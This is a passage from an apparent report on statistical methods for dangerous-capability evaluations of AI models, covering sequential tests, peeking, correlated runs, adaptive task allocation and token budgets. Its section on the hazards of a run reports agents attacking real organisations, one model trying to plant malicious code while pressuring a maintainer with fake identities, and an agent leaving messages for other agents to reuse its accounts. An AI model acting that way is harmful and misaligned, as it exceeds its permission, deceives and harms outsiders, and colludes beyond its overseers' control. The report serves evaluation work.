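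### Tasks of different difficulty

The calculation above assumes that all the tasks are equally hard. Computerized classification tests, which sort people into categories such as pass and fail, apply Wald's rule to questions of varied difficulty. In 1983, the psychometrician Mark Reckase suggested doing this with item response theory. The examiner chooses two levels of ability, one just below the pass mark and one just above, instead of two success rates. For each question, the success curve gives the chance of a correct answer at both levels, and the ratio of those chances is the multiplier.

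This example uses the three imaginary hacking tasks from earlier sections, Rasch's formula, a pass mark of 2, and abilities of 1.5 and 2.5 on either side of it.

| Task | Difficulty | Success rate at ability 1.5 | Success rate at ability 2.5 | Multiplier for a success | Multiplier for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a weak password | −1 | 92% | 97% | 1.05 | 0.39 |
| Exploit a known flaw | 1 | 62% | 82% | 1.31 | 0.48 |
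| Find an unknown flaw | 2.5 | 27% | 50% | 1.86 | 0.68 |

With the same error limits as before, four straight successes at finding unknown flaws would end the test with "above", and 12 straight failures would end it with "below". If the evaluator moved the two abilities further apart, to 1 and 3, two successes or six failures would be enough.

Faulty easy tasks are a risk here too. One failure on the password task counts more against a model than two failures to find an unknown flaw, so a broken password task could push the verdict on a dangerous model toward "below".

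Some classification tests instead stop when an interval around the candidate's estimated ability lies entirely on one side of the pass mark. This rule works best with questions whose difficulty is near the candidate's estimated ability, while Wald's rule works best with questions whose difficulty is near the pass mark.

### Claims that a capability is absent

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) apply these methods to dangerous capability evaluations. They treat "the model can't do this" as a claim that its success rate is below some limit, and work out how many runs would support it. When a capability is truly absent, a version of Wald's test needs up to 40% fewer runs on average than a fixed test with the same guarantees. They also check published evaluations and find that several widely cited negative findings were statistically underpowered,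 with too few runs for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

That criticism is more useful to evaluators than the 40% saving, because anyone can check a negative finding with the formula above. For example, seeing no successes in 20 runs is consistent with any true success rate up to about 14%. A company that cites such a result should be able to explain why a 14% success rate would be harmless.

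A test that is too small can also fail to clear a safe model. Suppose a model's true success rate is 1% and the evaluator wants to exclude 5%. If she plans 59 runs and allows no successes, the model has only a 55% chance of passing. Allowing one success in 93 runs excludes 5% with the same confidence and raises the model's chance of passing to 76%. Allowing two in 124 runs raises it to 87%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also cover evaluations of several capabilities at once, using corrections that make each test stricter. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With five capabilities and an overall error limit of 5%, each test has a limit of 1%, and the evaluator needs to see the model fail 90 times in a row, instead of 59, to exclude a 5% success rate.

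She needs this correction if she reports a separate verdict for each capability, because five tests give her five chances to miss a capability that is above its threshold. She doesn't need it if she reports only that the model is below all five thresholds, because she would have to miss every capability that is above its threshold to make that claim wrongly. False alarms do accumulate in that case. If each of five independent tests has a 10% chance of a false alarm, a safe model has a 41% chance of setting off at least one.

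### Precise or decided

The UK AI Security Institute's optstop, the tool that removed 57–97% of planned runs on ordinary benchmarks, instead decides when to stop based on how precisely it has estimated the success rate. After each batch of runs, it calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the success rate with a stated probability according to the posterior. By default, it uses a 97% interval and stops when the interval is less than five percentage points wide. It can also end the test earlier if the interval stops shrinking.

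This rule can stop testing too early when the success rate is near zero, because a string of failures narrows the interval before any rare success occurs. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. Pilditch tested this on artificial data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Optstop stopped after 120 runs and estimated the rate at 2.7% without the multiplier, but continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8% with it. None of the nine settings behind the 57–97% figure had a success rate low enough to trigger the multiplier, so evaluators looking for rare successes will probably save less.

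Interval width is the wrong stopping criterion when the goal is to decide which side of a threshold a model is on. Suppose the threshold is a 20% success rate and the interval after a few dozen runs is 40–75%. The model is clearly above the threshold, but a rule that requires an interval five points wide would take roughly 1,800 independent runs to satisfy. If the interval were instead 18–22%, the same rule would end the test even though the model could still be on either side of the threshold. Pilditch similarly describes precision rules as suited to measuring how well a model performs, and rules based on the strength of evidence as suited to choosing between alternatives fixed in advance.

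Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, tried both types of rule on stored results from 206 models that handle images and text. Stopping each test once the score was known to within 2.5 points either way saved 80% of the full benchmark's cost. In a separate experiment, they wanted scores to within two points, but only for models that scored at least 60. A precision rule alone used 50% of the samples. Also stopping tests of models that were clearly below 60 removed 86 models early and reduced this to 30%. Dropping models that are clearly below a cutoff is close to what a threshold evaluation needs, although this benchmark did not test dangerous capabilities.

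A sensible compromise is to first decide which side of the threshold the model is on, then use any remaining runs to improve the estimate, without delaying safeguards if the model is clearly above the threshold.

### The trouble with peeking

Arviv and colleagues had to correct for checking their results repeatedly, which statisticians call peeking. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid if the evaluator fixes the number of runs beforehand and calculates the interval once. If she recalculates it after every run and stops as soon as it excludes the threshold, each recalculation is another opportunity for random variation to produce a wrong result.

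Suppose a model succeeds exactly 20% of the time and 20% is the threshold. After every run, the evaluator checks whether she could declare the model below the threshold using an ordinary test with a 5% error rate. The earliest she could do so is after 14 straight failures, which happen 4.4% of the time. If the model succeeds once, she could make the same mistake at run 22, and if it succeeds twice, at run 30. By run 50, she will have wrongly declared the model below the threshold about 12% of the time. If she never stopped testing, she would eventually make the mistake with certainty.

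*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) shows the same problem in simulated surveys. In 1,000 simulations with no real effect, ordinary tests repeated after every ten respondents produced far too many false positives. A method designed for repeated checking kept the false positive rate below 5%. Readers usually can't detect peeking from published data. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that they need to know the researcher's stopping rule, which is a good reason for evaluators to publish theirs before the first run.

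One remedy is to plan a small number of looks at the results and use a stricter test at each. This is called group sequential testing, and Arviv and colleagues borrowed it from clinical trials. They used a version by the statistician Stuart Pocock that is equally strict at every look. With five looks and an overall error rate of 5%, each test allows an error rate of about 1.6%. This method suits evaluators who start a few dozen runs at once, since they have no reason to look between batches.

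Another remedy is an always-valid interval, whose guarantee holds however often the evaluator checks the results and whenever she stops. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) develops the idea for companies that compare two versions of a web page and watch the results as they come in.

It works like a bet in which the evaluator starts with $1 and wagers that the model's success rate is below 5%. Each failure multiplies her money by 0.99/0.95 = 1.042, and each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. If the true rate is 5%, she breaks even on average, since 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1. If it is higher, she loses on average. In either case, her chance of turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20, however long she plays. If she reaches $20, she can therefore exclude a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

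She needs 73 straight failures to reach $20, compared with 59 if she had fixed the number of runs. She needs the extra failures because she can check the results at any time. A success sets her back by about 39 failures but doesn't end the test. Wald's ratio is the same type of bet, which is why his test lets her check the results after every run.

Some always-valid methods require many more attempts. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rule that stops once the whole interval lies on one side of a limit, which is what a threshold test needs. But its interval uses a general formula that isn't tailored to rare successes, so an evaluator would need about 1,220 straight failures to exclude a 5% success rate with 95% confidence.

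Always-valid intervals can also work when tasks are chosen adaptively. *CELEUS* (2026) presents a method that predicts a model's result on every task, runs the tasks that seem most informative, and uses the actual results to correct the predictions. Tasks that were unlikely to be chosen count for more in the correction, so the estimate isn't biased toward the types of task the method chooses most often. The method reached its target precision with 54–62% fewer samples than the methods it was compared with.

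*CELEUS* gives a weaker guarantee for small task banks, so it widens its interval to allow for the chance that the tasks in the bank may not represent all the tasks that matter. With 228 tasks, as many as METR had in January 2026, and half of a 5% error allowance set aside for this correction, the interval grows by almost ten percentage points on each side, even if the evaluator runs every task. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) found that always-valid intervals shrank faster with random task selection than with adaptive selection on some of their artificial datasets.

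### Do Bayesians need to worry?

Many Bayesians say that an evaluator can check the results as often as she likes during testing. A posterior depends on the prior and the results, so 27 straight failures are the same evidence whether she planned 27 runs or stopped there because she liked the answer. Pilditch uses this argument, called the stopping rule principle, to justify optstop's repeated checks.

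The argument is correct, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on errors. Suppose an evaluator tests many models and her prior matches how their success rates vary. Of the models she gives a 5% chance of being above the threshold, about 5% will be above it, whatever her stopping rule. But she may still miss more than 5% of the models that are just above the threshold. Her prior may also be wrong, and with few results it can determine the verdict. In Wald's example, two successes raise the probability that the model is above the threshold from 50% to 94%. If she had started at 10%, they would have raised it only to 64%.

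Even ordinary posterior intervals can be too narrow. In one of Pilditch's simulations, with moderate variation between tasks, 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. An evaluator can find such problems beforehand by simulating models just above and just below the pass mark, applying her stopping rule, and counting the wrong verdicts. If she wrongly places too many models below the mark, she can require stronger evidence for that verdict.

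### Correlated runs

Every count in this section is optimistic because it assumes that the runs are independent. METR's data showed that runs on the same task tend to end the same way.

In an extreme case, a model always solves 5% of the tasks of some type and always fails the rest. If the evaluator runs 59 different tasks, drawn at random, the chance of seeing only failures is about 5%. If she runs ten tasks six times each, the chance is about 60%, because repeating a task always gives the same result. After 60 failures, she would believe that she had ruled out a 5% success rate, though she had tried only ten tasks.

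In practice, repeats add a little. A standard formula gives the number of independent runs that a set of correlated ones is worth:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per task, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between runs on the same task. In the earlier GPT-5 example, ρ is two-thirds, so the 60 runs on ten tasks were equivalent to only about 14 independent runs. Fourteen straight failures exclude a success rate of 20%, a much weaker claim than excluding 5%.

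Correlation also causes false alarms. Two early successes end Wald's test in the example, but if both come from one task that is easy for the model, they are closer to one success as evidence. A safe model that always solves the same 5% of tasks and fails the rest would pass a randomly chosen task twice 5% of the time, but would pass two different tasks only 0.25% of the time. The simplest protection is to count only the first run on each task. Pilditch acknowledges that optstop treats repeated runs as more independent than they may be, which makes its estimates look precise too soon.

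Results on different tasks can still be correlated. If a tool is broken or the token budget is too small, the model may fail all 59 tasks for that reason. No statistical correction will reveal this, so someone has to read the transcripts of the failures.

### What the errors cost

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, left the investigator to decide which risks of a wrong decision were acceptable. Factory inspectors often accept a 5% chance of rejecting a good batch and a 10% chance of accepting a bad one. *Attribute Sampling Plans* advises them to lower whichever limit applies to the more serious mistake. For dangerous capabilities, that mistake is usually missing that a model has crossed the threshold. This corresponds to accepting a bad batch, so that risk should usually have the lower limit, the reverse of common factory practice.

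The next table shows how the limits affect the test with a dangerous rate of 20% and a safe rate of 5%.

| Limit on missed crossings | Limit on false alarms | Straight successes for "above" | Straight failures for "below" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4 | 14 |
| 5% | 5% | 3 | 18 |
| 1% | 10% | 2 | 27 |
| 1% | 1% | 4 | 27 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2 | 40 |

The number of failures the evaluator needs depends mostly on the limit on missed crossings, and the number of successes depends mostly on the limit on false alarms. Cutting the chance of a missed crossing from 1% to 0.1% takes 13 more failures in a row, which adds little work if enough different tasks exist.

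If the evaluator can put a price on each error, she can choose the limits by comparing total costs. Suppose a missed crossing costs $9 million, a false alarm $1 million and a run $200, and the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. With limits of 1% for missed crossings and 10% for false alarms, the expected cost of errors is at most

0.5 × 0.01 × $9 million + 0.5 × 0.10 × $1 million = $95,000.

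Swapping the two limits would raise this to $455,000. Limiting both false alarms and missed crossings to 1% would reduce it to $50,000. That stricter test would need about ten more runs on average, at a cost of about $2,000, so at these prices the evaluator should run it. Nobody knows the real cost of a missed crossing to within a factor of nine, and probably not even to within a factor of a hundred. But if a run costs hundreds of dollars and errors cost millions, stopping early to save money makes sense only when the evidence is very strong.

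At the same prices, the evaluator should keep testing even after she has a preferred verdict. As in the panel example, the verdict should change to "below" when the probability that the model is above the threshold falls under 10%. Starting from 50–50, 13 straight failures are enough for that. She should say "below" if she has to decide then, but a 10% chance of a $9 million mistake is worth reducing further when she can buy another run for $200.

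Sometimes the evaluator can't do another run, because the model's release date has arrived or she has used every suitable task. The stopping rule therefore needs a maximum number of runs and a verdict for tests that reach it. With these costs, she should treat the model as above the threshold unless the probability that it is has fallen below 10%. OpenAI's decision to tighten security when it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra followed similar logic. This rule also gives a developer a reason to provide enough time and tasks, since an unfinished test would usually mean stronger safeguards.

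## Dividing runs among tasks and stages of testing

Counting only the first run on each task makes sense when the tasks are a sample from a larger set, such as all two-hour software tasks. But sometimes each task matters in itself. A cyber evaluation might have 30 tasks, each a bottleneck in a different type of attack, and the evaluator might want to know how many the model can do reliably, meaning with a success rate above a set level. With only one run per task, she can't distinguish a task the model does 60% of the time from one it does 99% of the time.

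The right success rate to test for depends on the threat. If one failed attempt would expose the attacker, only a high rate is useful to him, perhaps 90%, but a rate of a few percent makes more sense if he can try repeatedly without being noticed.

### Thresholding bandits

Suppose the level is 50% and the evaluator has 300 runs to divide among the 30 tasks. Giving each task ten runs would waste runs on tasks that are easy to place above or below the level. The number of runs needed to place a task grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between its success rate and the level, so a task that the model solves 60% of the time needs about 16 times as many runs as one that it solves 90% of the time.

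Statisticians call this a thresholding bandit problem. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates, and a gambler must choose which arm to pull next. Here an arm is a task and a pull is a run. In many bandit problems, the goal is to find the best arm. For example, *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) treated translation models as the arms and gave the leading models more of the human judging. In a thresholding bandit, the goal is to determine whether each arm's rate is above or below a set level. Most of the budget goes to arms whose rates are hard to distinguish from that level, and the best arm may need very few pulls.

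Andrea Locatelli, Maurilio Gutzeit and Alexandra Carpentier published a simple rule for choosing which task to run next in 2016. In the rule's most basic form, the evaluator takes the distance between each task's observed success rate and the level, multiplies it by the square root of the task's number of runs so far, and next runs the task with the smallest product. With a level of 50%, a task with four successes in four runs scores 0.5 × 2 = 1. A task with five successes in nine runs scores 0.056 × 3 = 0.17, so it gets the next run.

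### Two tasks by hand

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, use a Bayesian method that also gives a posterior for the number of tasks above the level. They describe each task's unknown success rate with a Beta distribution, a curve over the rates from 0% to 100% whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The method works as follows:

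1. Start every task with the same a and b. Setting both to 1 treats all success rates as equally likely.
2. After a success, add 1 to that task's a. After a failure, add 1 to its b.
3. For each task, calculate q, the probability that its success rate is above the level.
4. Add up the q's to get the expected number of tasks above the level. Add up q(1 − q) to get the variance of that number, which measures how uncertain it is.
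5. For each task, calculate how much one more run would reduce the variance on average, and run the task with the largest reduction.

When the level is 50% and a and b are whole numbers, q is the chance of getting fewer than a heads in a + b − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The table shows the calculation for two tasks that have each had three runs.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Results so far | 3 successes, 0 failures | 2 successes, 1 failure |
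| a and b | 4 and 1 | 3 and 2 |
| Probability that the rate is above 50% (q) | 0.938 | 0.688 |
| Variance now, q(1 − q) | 0.059 | 0.215 |
| Chance that the next run succeeds, a/(a + b) | 80% | 60% |
| Variance after a success | 0.030 | 0.152 |
| Variance after a failure | 0.152 | 0.250 |
| Expected variance after the run | 0.055 | 0.191 |
| Expected reduction | 0.004 | 0.023 |

The evaluator should run task B, where the expected reduction is six times as large. If the run fails, she will be less certain about task B, but averaged over the possible outcomes, the run will make her more certain. At this point the probability is 64% that both tasks are above the level, 34% that exactly one is, and 2% that neither is.

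This uses the same one-step-ahead logic as expected information gain on a single ability scale, but it needs no difficulty values or earlier models. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) instead recommends adding samples until credible intervals reach a chosen width. Like optstop's rule, this precision rule ignores the level.

### How many runs it saves

Kher and colleagues tested the method by replaying stored outputs from small OpenAI models 1,000 times. It needed 43–44% fewer runs on average than giving every task the same number on two agentic benchmarks: GAIA, where an agent answers questions by searching the web, and ALFWorld, where it does household chores in a text simulation. On GAIA, the method took about eight runs per question to reduce the average error to half a question, while equal division took about 14. It needed over 50% fewer runs on MT-Bench, which the researchers used to count the prompts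 on which a judge reliably preferred one model's answers to another's.

The method saved no runs on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests that a model should refuse, when the level was a refusal rate of 95%. The model refused about 95 of the requests more often than that. With the researchers' prior, it takes about 38 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a request's refusal rate is above 95%. Nearly every request needed that many runs, so moving runs from one request to another didn't help. At a level of 80%, nine refusals in a row are enough, so the method could concentrate on the few doubtful requests. It saved 54–84% of the runs at levels of 80% and lower.

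An evaluator can therefore guess in advance whether the method will help. It should help if some tasks are easy for the model, some are hopeless and a few are uncertain, as METR found with GPT-5. It won't help if almost every task has a success rate close to the level. It's also unlikely to help if a weak model fails at everything and the level is very low, because each task then needs dozens of failures.

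The reported savings measure how quickly the method reaches the answer that all the stored runs would give. That answer may be wrong, since GAIA and ALFWorld had only 20 stored runs per task. Kher and colleagues also compared their estimates with a simple count of the tasks whose observed success rate was above the level. Against this count, after ten runs per task, equal division had only 11% more error than the adaptive method on GAIA and 2% more on ALFWorld. The simple count is noisy too, as they point out, but an evaluator shouldn't rely on saving 40% of her runs without losing accuracy.

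She also may not be able to do eight runs per task. After an average of one run per question on GAIA, the adaptive method had left a third of the questions untried, and its estimates for those came entirely from the prior. After an average of two, it had tried every question.

Repeated runs have the more lasting benefit of correcting misleading results from a single run. In one run on GAIA, with the randomness in the model's output turned off, the agent answered 17 of 27 questions correctly, but the posterior suggested that it could answer only about six of them more than 90% of the time. In a single run on ALFWorld, the agent failed four of 15 tasks, but it solved two of those four in at least ten of 15 further attempts. In a dangerous capability test, two such failures could lead evaluators to miss that a model has crossed a danger threshold. However, none of the four benchmarks measures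 a dangerous capability. JailbreakBench comes closest, but it tests whether a model will help with a harmful request, not how capable its help would be.

The method can also compare two models. An evaluator needs this comparison when a company argues that its new model adds little risk beyond that of an existing one. She chooses the task that would most reduce uncertainty about the difference between the models, and runs both on it. In a simulation with 50 tasks and only 25 runs per model, this identified the better model 84% of the time, compared with 73% for equal division.

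### Learning from related tasks

Kher and colleagues treat tasks as independent, so a success at exploiting one browser flaw doesn't affect the estimate for a similar flaw. That wastes evidence when each task has had only two or three runs. The opposite approach, giving every browser task the same success rate, hides real differences between them. Partial pooling is a compromise that pulls each task's estimate toward the average of its family, most strongly when the task has had few runs. A simple version is

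pooled estimate = (km + s) / (k + n)

Here s is the number of successes in n runs of the task, m is the family's average success rate, and k is the number of runs the family average counts for.

The value of k can change an evaluation's conclusion. Suppose a model succeeds on 5% of runs in a family of tasks, but solves one particular task in both of its two runs. The pooled estimate for that task is 14% if k is 20 and 68% if k is 1. A large k is right if the tasks in a family are much alike, because two successes on one of them are then probably luck, while a small k is right if the model always solves a few tasks and always fails the rest. METR's repeated runs of the same task usually had the same outcome, which suggests a small k. If k is too large, an evaluator may miss the one attack that a model has mastered, because pooling pulls the estimate for that attack toward the family's average.

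Hierarchical models estimate the amount of variation between tasks from the results, so evaluators don't have to guess k. AISI's *HiBayES* describes a framework for fitting such models to AI evaluations. In a typical model, the log-odds of success are the sum of an overall average and adjustments for the task and its family. Evaluators can add terms for the scaffold or other test conditions to separate their effects from differences between tasks. With only a few tasks per family, though, the results contain little evidence about how much tasks vary, so the estimate of that variation depends heavily on its prior.

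Trials on ordinary benchmarks support the approach. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that methods that ignored the grouping of results gave biased estimates, which could make two models look different when they weren't. On an agentic benchmark, hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates. Their estimate of the effect of reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount and structure of the data than the estimate from the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of results. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped test prompts by similarity of meaning instead of relying on labelled families. This reduced the average error by 4–73% on tests of how well models resist attacks. Because that range is so wide, an evaluator should simulate her own test before counting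 on a particular gain.

### Several risk areas at once

Pooling makes less sense across risk areas, because skill at hacking is weak evidence of skill at biology. Evaluators also usually want a separate verdict for each area. This calls for the Bonferroni correction described earlier, in which the permitted chances of missing a crossing in each area add up to the overall limit. These chances don't have to be equal, so the evaluator has some control over which areas get the extra runs.

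Suppose an evaluator tests cyber and biology with an overall limit of 5% on the chance of missing a threshold crossing, and wants to exclude a success rate of 5% or more in each area. A cyber run costs $200 and a biology run, with expert grading, costs $1,000. If she splits the limit evenly, she needs 72 straight failures in each area, at a total cost of $86,400. If she allows 1% for cyber and 4% for biology, she needs 90 and 63 failures, and the total falls to $81,000. If she thinks a missed crossing in biology would be much worse, she can allow 4% for cyber and 1% for biology, and the total rises to $102,600. Being stricter about the worse danger therefore adds only modestly to the cost, so severity seems a better guide to the split than cost.

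To limit false alarms across areas, the evaluator can use new tasks to retest only the areas that raised an alarm. With five areas and a 10% false alarm rate in each, this cuts a safe model's chance of at least one false alarm from 41% to about 5%, if the second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent. However, either test can now miss a model that is above a threshold, so a 1% chance of a missed crossing rises to about 2%.

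### Cheap tests first

Retesting after an alarm is a simple form of multistage testing, in which a model's result at one stage determines whether it goes on to a more expensive one. For biological weapons risks, the first stage could be an automated screen that asks a model hundreds of questions and scores the answers, which AISI describes as a common way to assess capabilities quickly. Models that do well could go on to longer tasks that experts grade. The last stage could be a human uplift trial, in which one group does a harmless laboratory task with the model's help and another with ordinary tools such as web search.

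This design's weakness is that later stages cannot catch a dangerous model that the screen has cleared. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 model versions are dangerous, and the errors at each stage are independent. The screen costs $2,000 per version, misses 10% of the dangerous ones and flags 30% of the safe ones. Expert grading costs $30,000, misses 5% and flags 20%. The uplift trial costs $500,000, misses 5% and flags 5%.

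| Stage | Dangerous versions still flagged | Safe versions still flagged | Cost of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 900 | – |
| Automated screen | 90 | 270 | $2 million |
| Expert grading | 86 | 54 | $10.8 million |
| Uplift trial | 81 | 3 | $69.8 million |

The three stages together cost about $83 million, compared with $500 million for an uplift trial of every version. But they miss 19 dangerous versions, while trials alone would miss five. Even if expert grading and the uplift trial were perfect, the three stages would still miss ten. Halving the uplift trial's miss rate would catch only two more.

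The screen should flag versions more readily. Suppose lowering the score at which it flags a version cuts its miss rate to 1% but makes it flag 60% of the safe versions. The three stages then catch 89 dangerous versions instead of 81, at a total cost of $122 million. Each extra one caught adds about $5 million, which is worth paying because it is less than the earlier price of $9 million for a missed crossing. The screen should therefore be a rule-out test, and evaluators should put serious elicitation effort into it, even though it is the cheap stage.

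The evaluators won't learn how many dangerous versions the screen misses if they examine only the versions it flags. They also have to send some unflagged versions to expert grading, preferably including those that came closest to being flagged. A random sample of the rest would help reveal models with unusual skills that the screen's questions don't cover.

Adaptive allocation can also reduce the work at the expert stage. Kher and colleagues extended their method to answers graded on a scale, and it matched the accuracy of equal division with 81–88% less grading. The grader was a language model, so the saving for human experts is less certain. Uplift trials are harder to shorten because recruiting and training people takes time, even when a trial needs few of them. A developer that waits for the result before adding safeguards may leave a dangerous model without them for months. It would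 be safer to add the safeguards when a model fails the expert stage and remove them if the trial clears it.

### The hazards of a run

Besides taking money and time, some runs can harm people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation of seven models on simulated networks, over 122 runs. AISI gave the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse, to measure what the models could do at their best. In ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

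AISI stopped the related runs within about an hour of discovering the problem on July 28, and later paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October 1 the institute had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed its test designs, and could resume most of its evaluation work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic also suspended external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after three incidents of its own. In one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies*, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a domain name with a fictional target. Anthropic's external evaluations restarted after about a month.

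An evaluator choosing a run can account for this hazard by adding its expected cost to the run's price. Suppose two tasks each cost $200 to run. One runs in a sealed environment and has an expected information gain of 0.15 bits. The other needs the internet and is more realistic, with an expected gain of 0.25 bits, but it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an incident that would cost $500,000 in investigation, delays and damage. That adds $500 to the expected cost of each internet run. The sealed task then gives 0.75 bits per $1,000 and the internet task 0.36, so the evaluator should start with the sealed task, even though the internet task would be the better choice on price alone.

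Both the probability and the cost in such a calculation are very rough. AISI's ten runs in 122 came from a single evaluation under unusual conditions, and AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The $500,000 also leaves out the harm from suspending tests, which may be larger. While an institute's riskiest tests are on hold, it can't use them to check new models, so an incident in one evaluation can cause it to miss threshold crossings in others.

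Without internet access, a model might fail tasks that it could complete with it. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, from Irregular, a company that runs cyber evaluations, argues that controlled access is sometimes essential because real attackers rely on the internet. This suggests running tests without internet access first and allowing it only if the results are inconclusive. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.

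Adaptive testing may make some of these hazards worse. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks lead models to more transgressive solutions, and in several of its runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. If a test sets the difficulty of every task at the pass mark, a weak model will face a series of nearly impossible tasks. The evaluator can reduce the risk by starting with easier tasks, dropping the hard ones once the verdict is clear, and checking that each task has a solution within the rules.

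Running many attempts at once also made some runs in AISI's evaluation dependent on others. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A success by one of these later agents would have been weaker evidence of what the model could do alone. With smaller batches, evaluators can more easily notice such contact before it spreads and remove what earlier agents left behind.

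Before the first run, the evaluator should also decide which agent actions will end the test immediately, and whether to judge a test ended this way by the same rule as any other unfinished test.

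## Searching over elicitation effort

A model that fails 59 different hacking tasks in a row with 2 million tokens per run might solve several of them with 50 million. The failures rule out a success rate of 5% or more only at the 2-million-token limit, which the evaluator chose. Elicitation effort is therefore a second variable to search over, alongside task difficulty.

A verdict that a model is above the danger threshold can be final even if the evaluators made little effort to elicit its capabilities, but a verdict of "below" holds only up to the level of effort they tried. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model whose success rate might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. In AISI's data, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, which in this example would be 5.4. The model would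 then succeed 17.5% of the time with 10 million tokens and 23% with 20 million. If the pass mark were 20%, evaluators would judge the model "below" with the smaller of these budgets and "above" with the larger.

A capability curve plots performance against effort, usually the token budget. If the curve is still rising at the highest effort tested, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

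### Runs that end too soon

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, divide runs into those that end with a correct answer, those that end with a wrong one, and those that reach the token limit first. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One attempt gave the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another gave a wrong answer, 353, after 3,032. A third was still testing small primes when it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. Statisticians call the third run a censored observation. It would have taken more than 4,096 tokens to finish, but nobody knows how many more, or whether its answer would have been right.

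Evaluators often count censored runs as failures, which biases the score downward. Leaving them out also biases it, usually upward. In an invented example, an evaluator does ten runs with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and ten with a limit of 50 million.

| Result | 2.5M limit | 50M limit |
|---|---|---|
| Success within 2.5M tokens | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong answer within 2.5M tokens | 1 | 1 |
| Success between 2.5M and 50M | – | 3 |
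| Wrong answer between 2.5M and 50M | – | 2 |
| Unfinished at the limit | 7 | 2 |

Counting unfinished runs as failures gives a success rate of 7/20, or 35%. Leaving them out gives 7/11, or 64%. A better method uses each run for as long as it lasted. Of the 20 runs, 20% succeeded within 2.5 million tokens and 70% were still going. Seven of those could continue, and three of the seven succeeded. The estimated success rate at 50 million tokens is therefore

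0.20 + 0.70 × 3/7 = 0.50.

Jiang and colleagues apply the same idea at every token count. In their calculation, a finished run contributes the probability of ending in that way at that point, and a censored run contributes the probability of still being unfinished at the limit. They tested the method on competition mathematics, not on dangerous tasks. The method requires that the limit not depend on how the run was going. If a supervisor stops the runs that look hopeless, the ones that continue are unusually promising, and the estimate will be too high.

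Time limits can also affect one model much more than another. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), which tests circuit layout design, GLM-5.3 Flash ran out of time in 51 of 120 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none.

Still, raising the limit doesn't always help a model that reaches it. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model hit the token limit in about 81% of its failed runs on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, but that much larger budgets barely raised its success rate. The only way to find out whether a higher limit would help is to let some runs continue longer. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests how well agents write new tasks for training other models, did this by raising the time limit from 45 minutes to 180. Of its three groups of tasks, the one with the lowest score at 45 minutes gained the most, so a low score at a small budget is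 a poor guide to where extra effort will help.

### Twelve models on seven benchmarks

The broadest evidence on token budgets comes from McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also reused AISI's results from two cyber tests, which brought the total to 12 models. The tests were a set of 71 hacking puzzles and The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Each model attempted each task five times.

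The set-up was deliberately simple. Each run had a limit of between 5 million and 100 million tokens. When a run's history grew too long for the model to read at once, the model replaced the older parts with a summary. On the five main benchmarks, it could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a separate model ended the run if the answers became repetitive. McFadyen and colleagues did the whole experiment twice, once telling the model whether each answer was correct and once without telling it.

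The table gives the average gain from the highest budget that other evaluators commonly use to the highest one in the experiment.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Highest budget tested | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M tokens | 10M | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16M | 30M | 0.3 |
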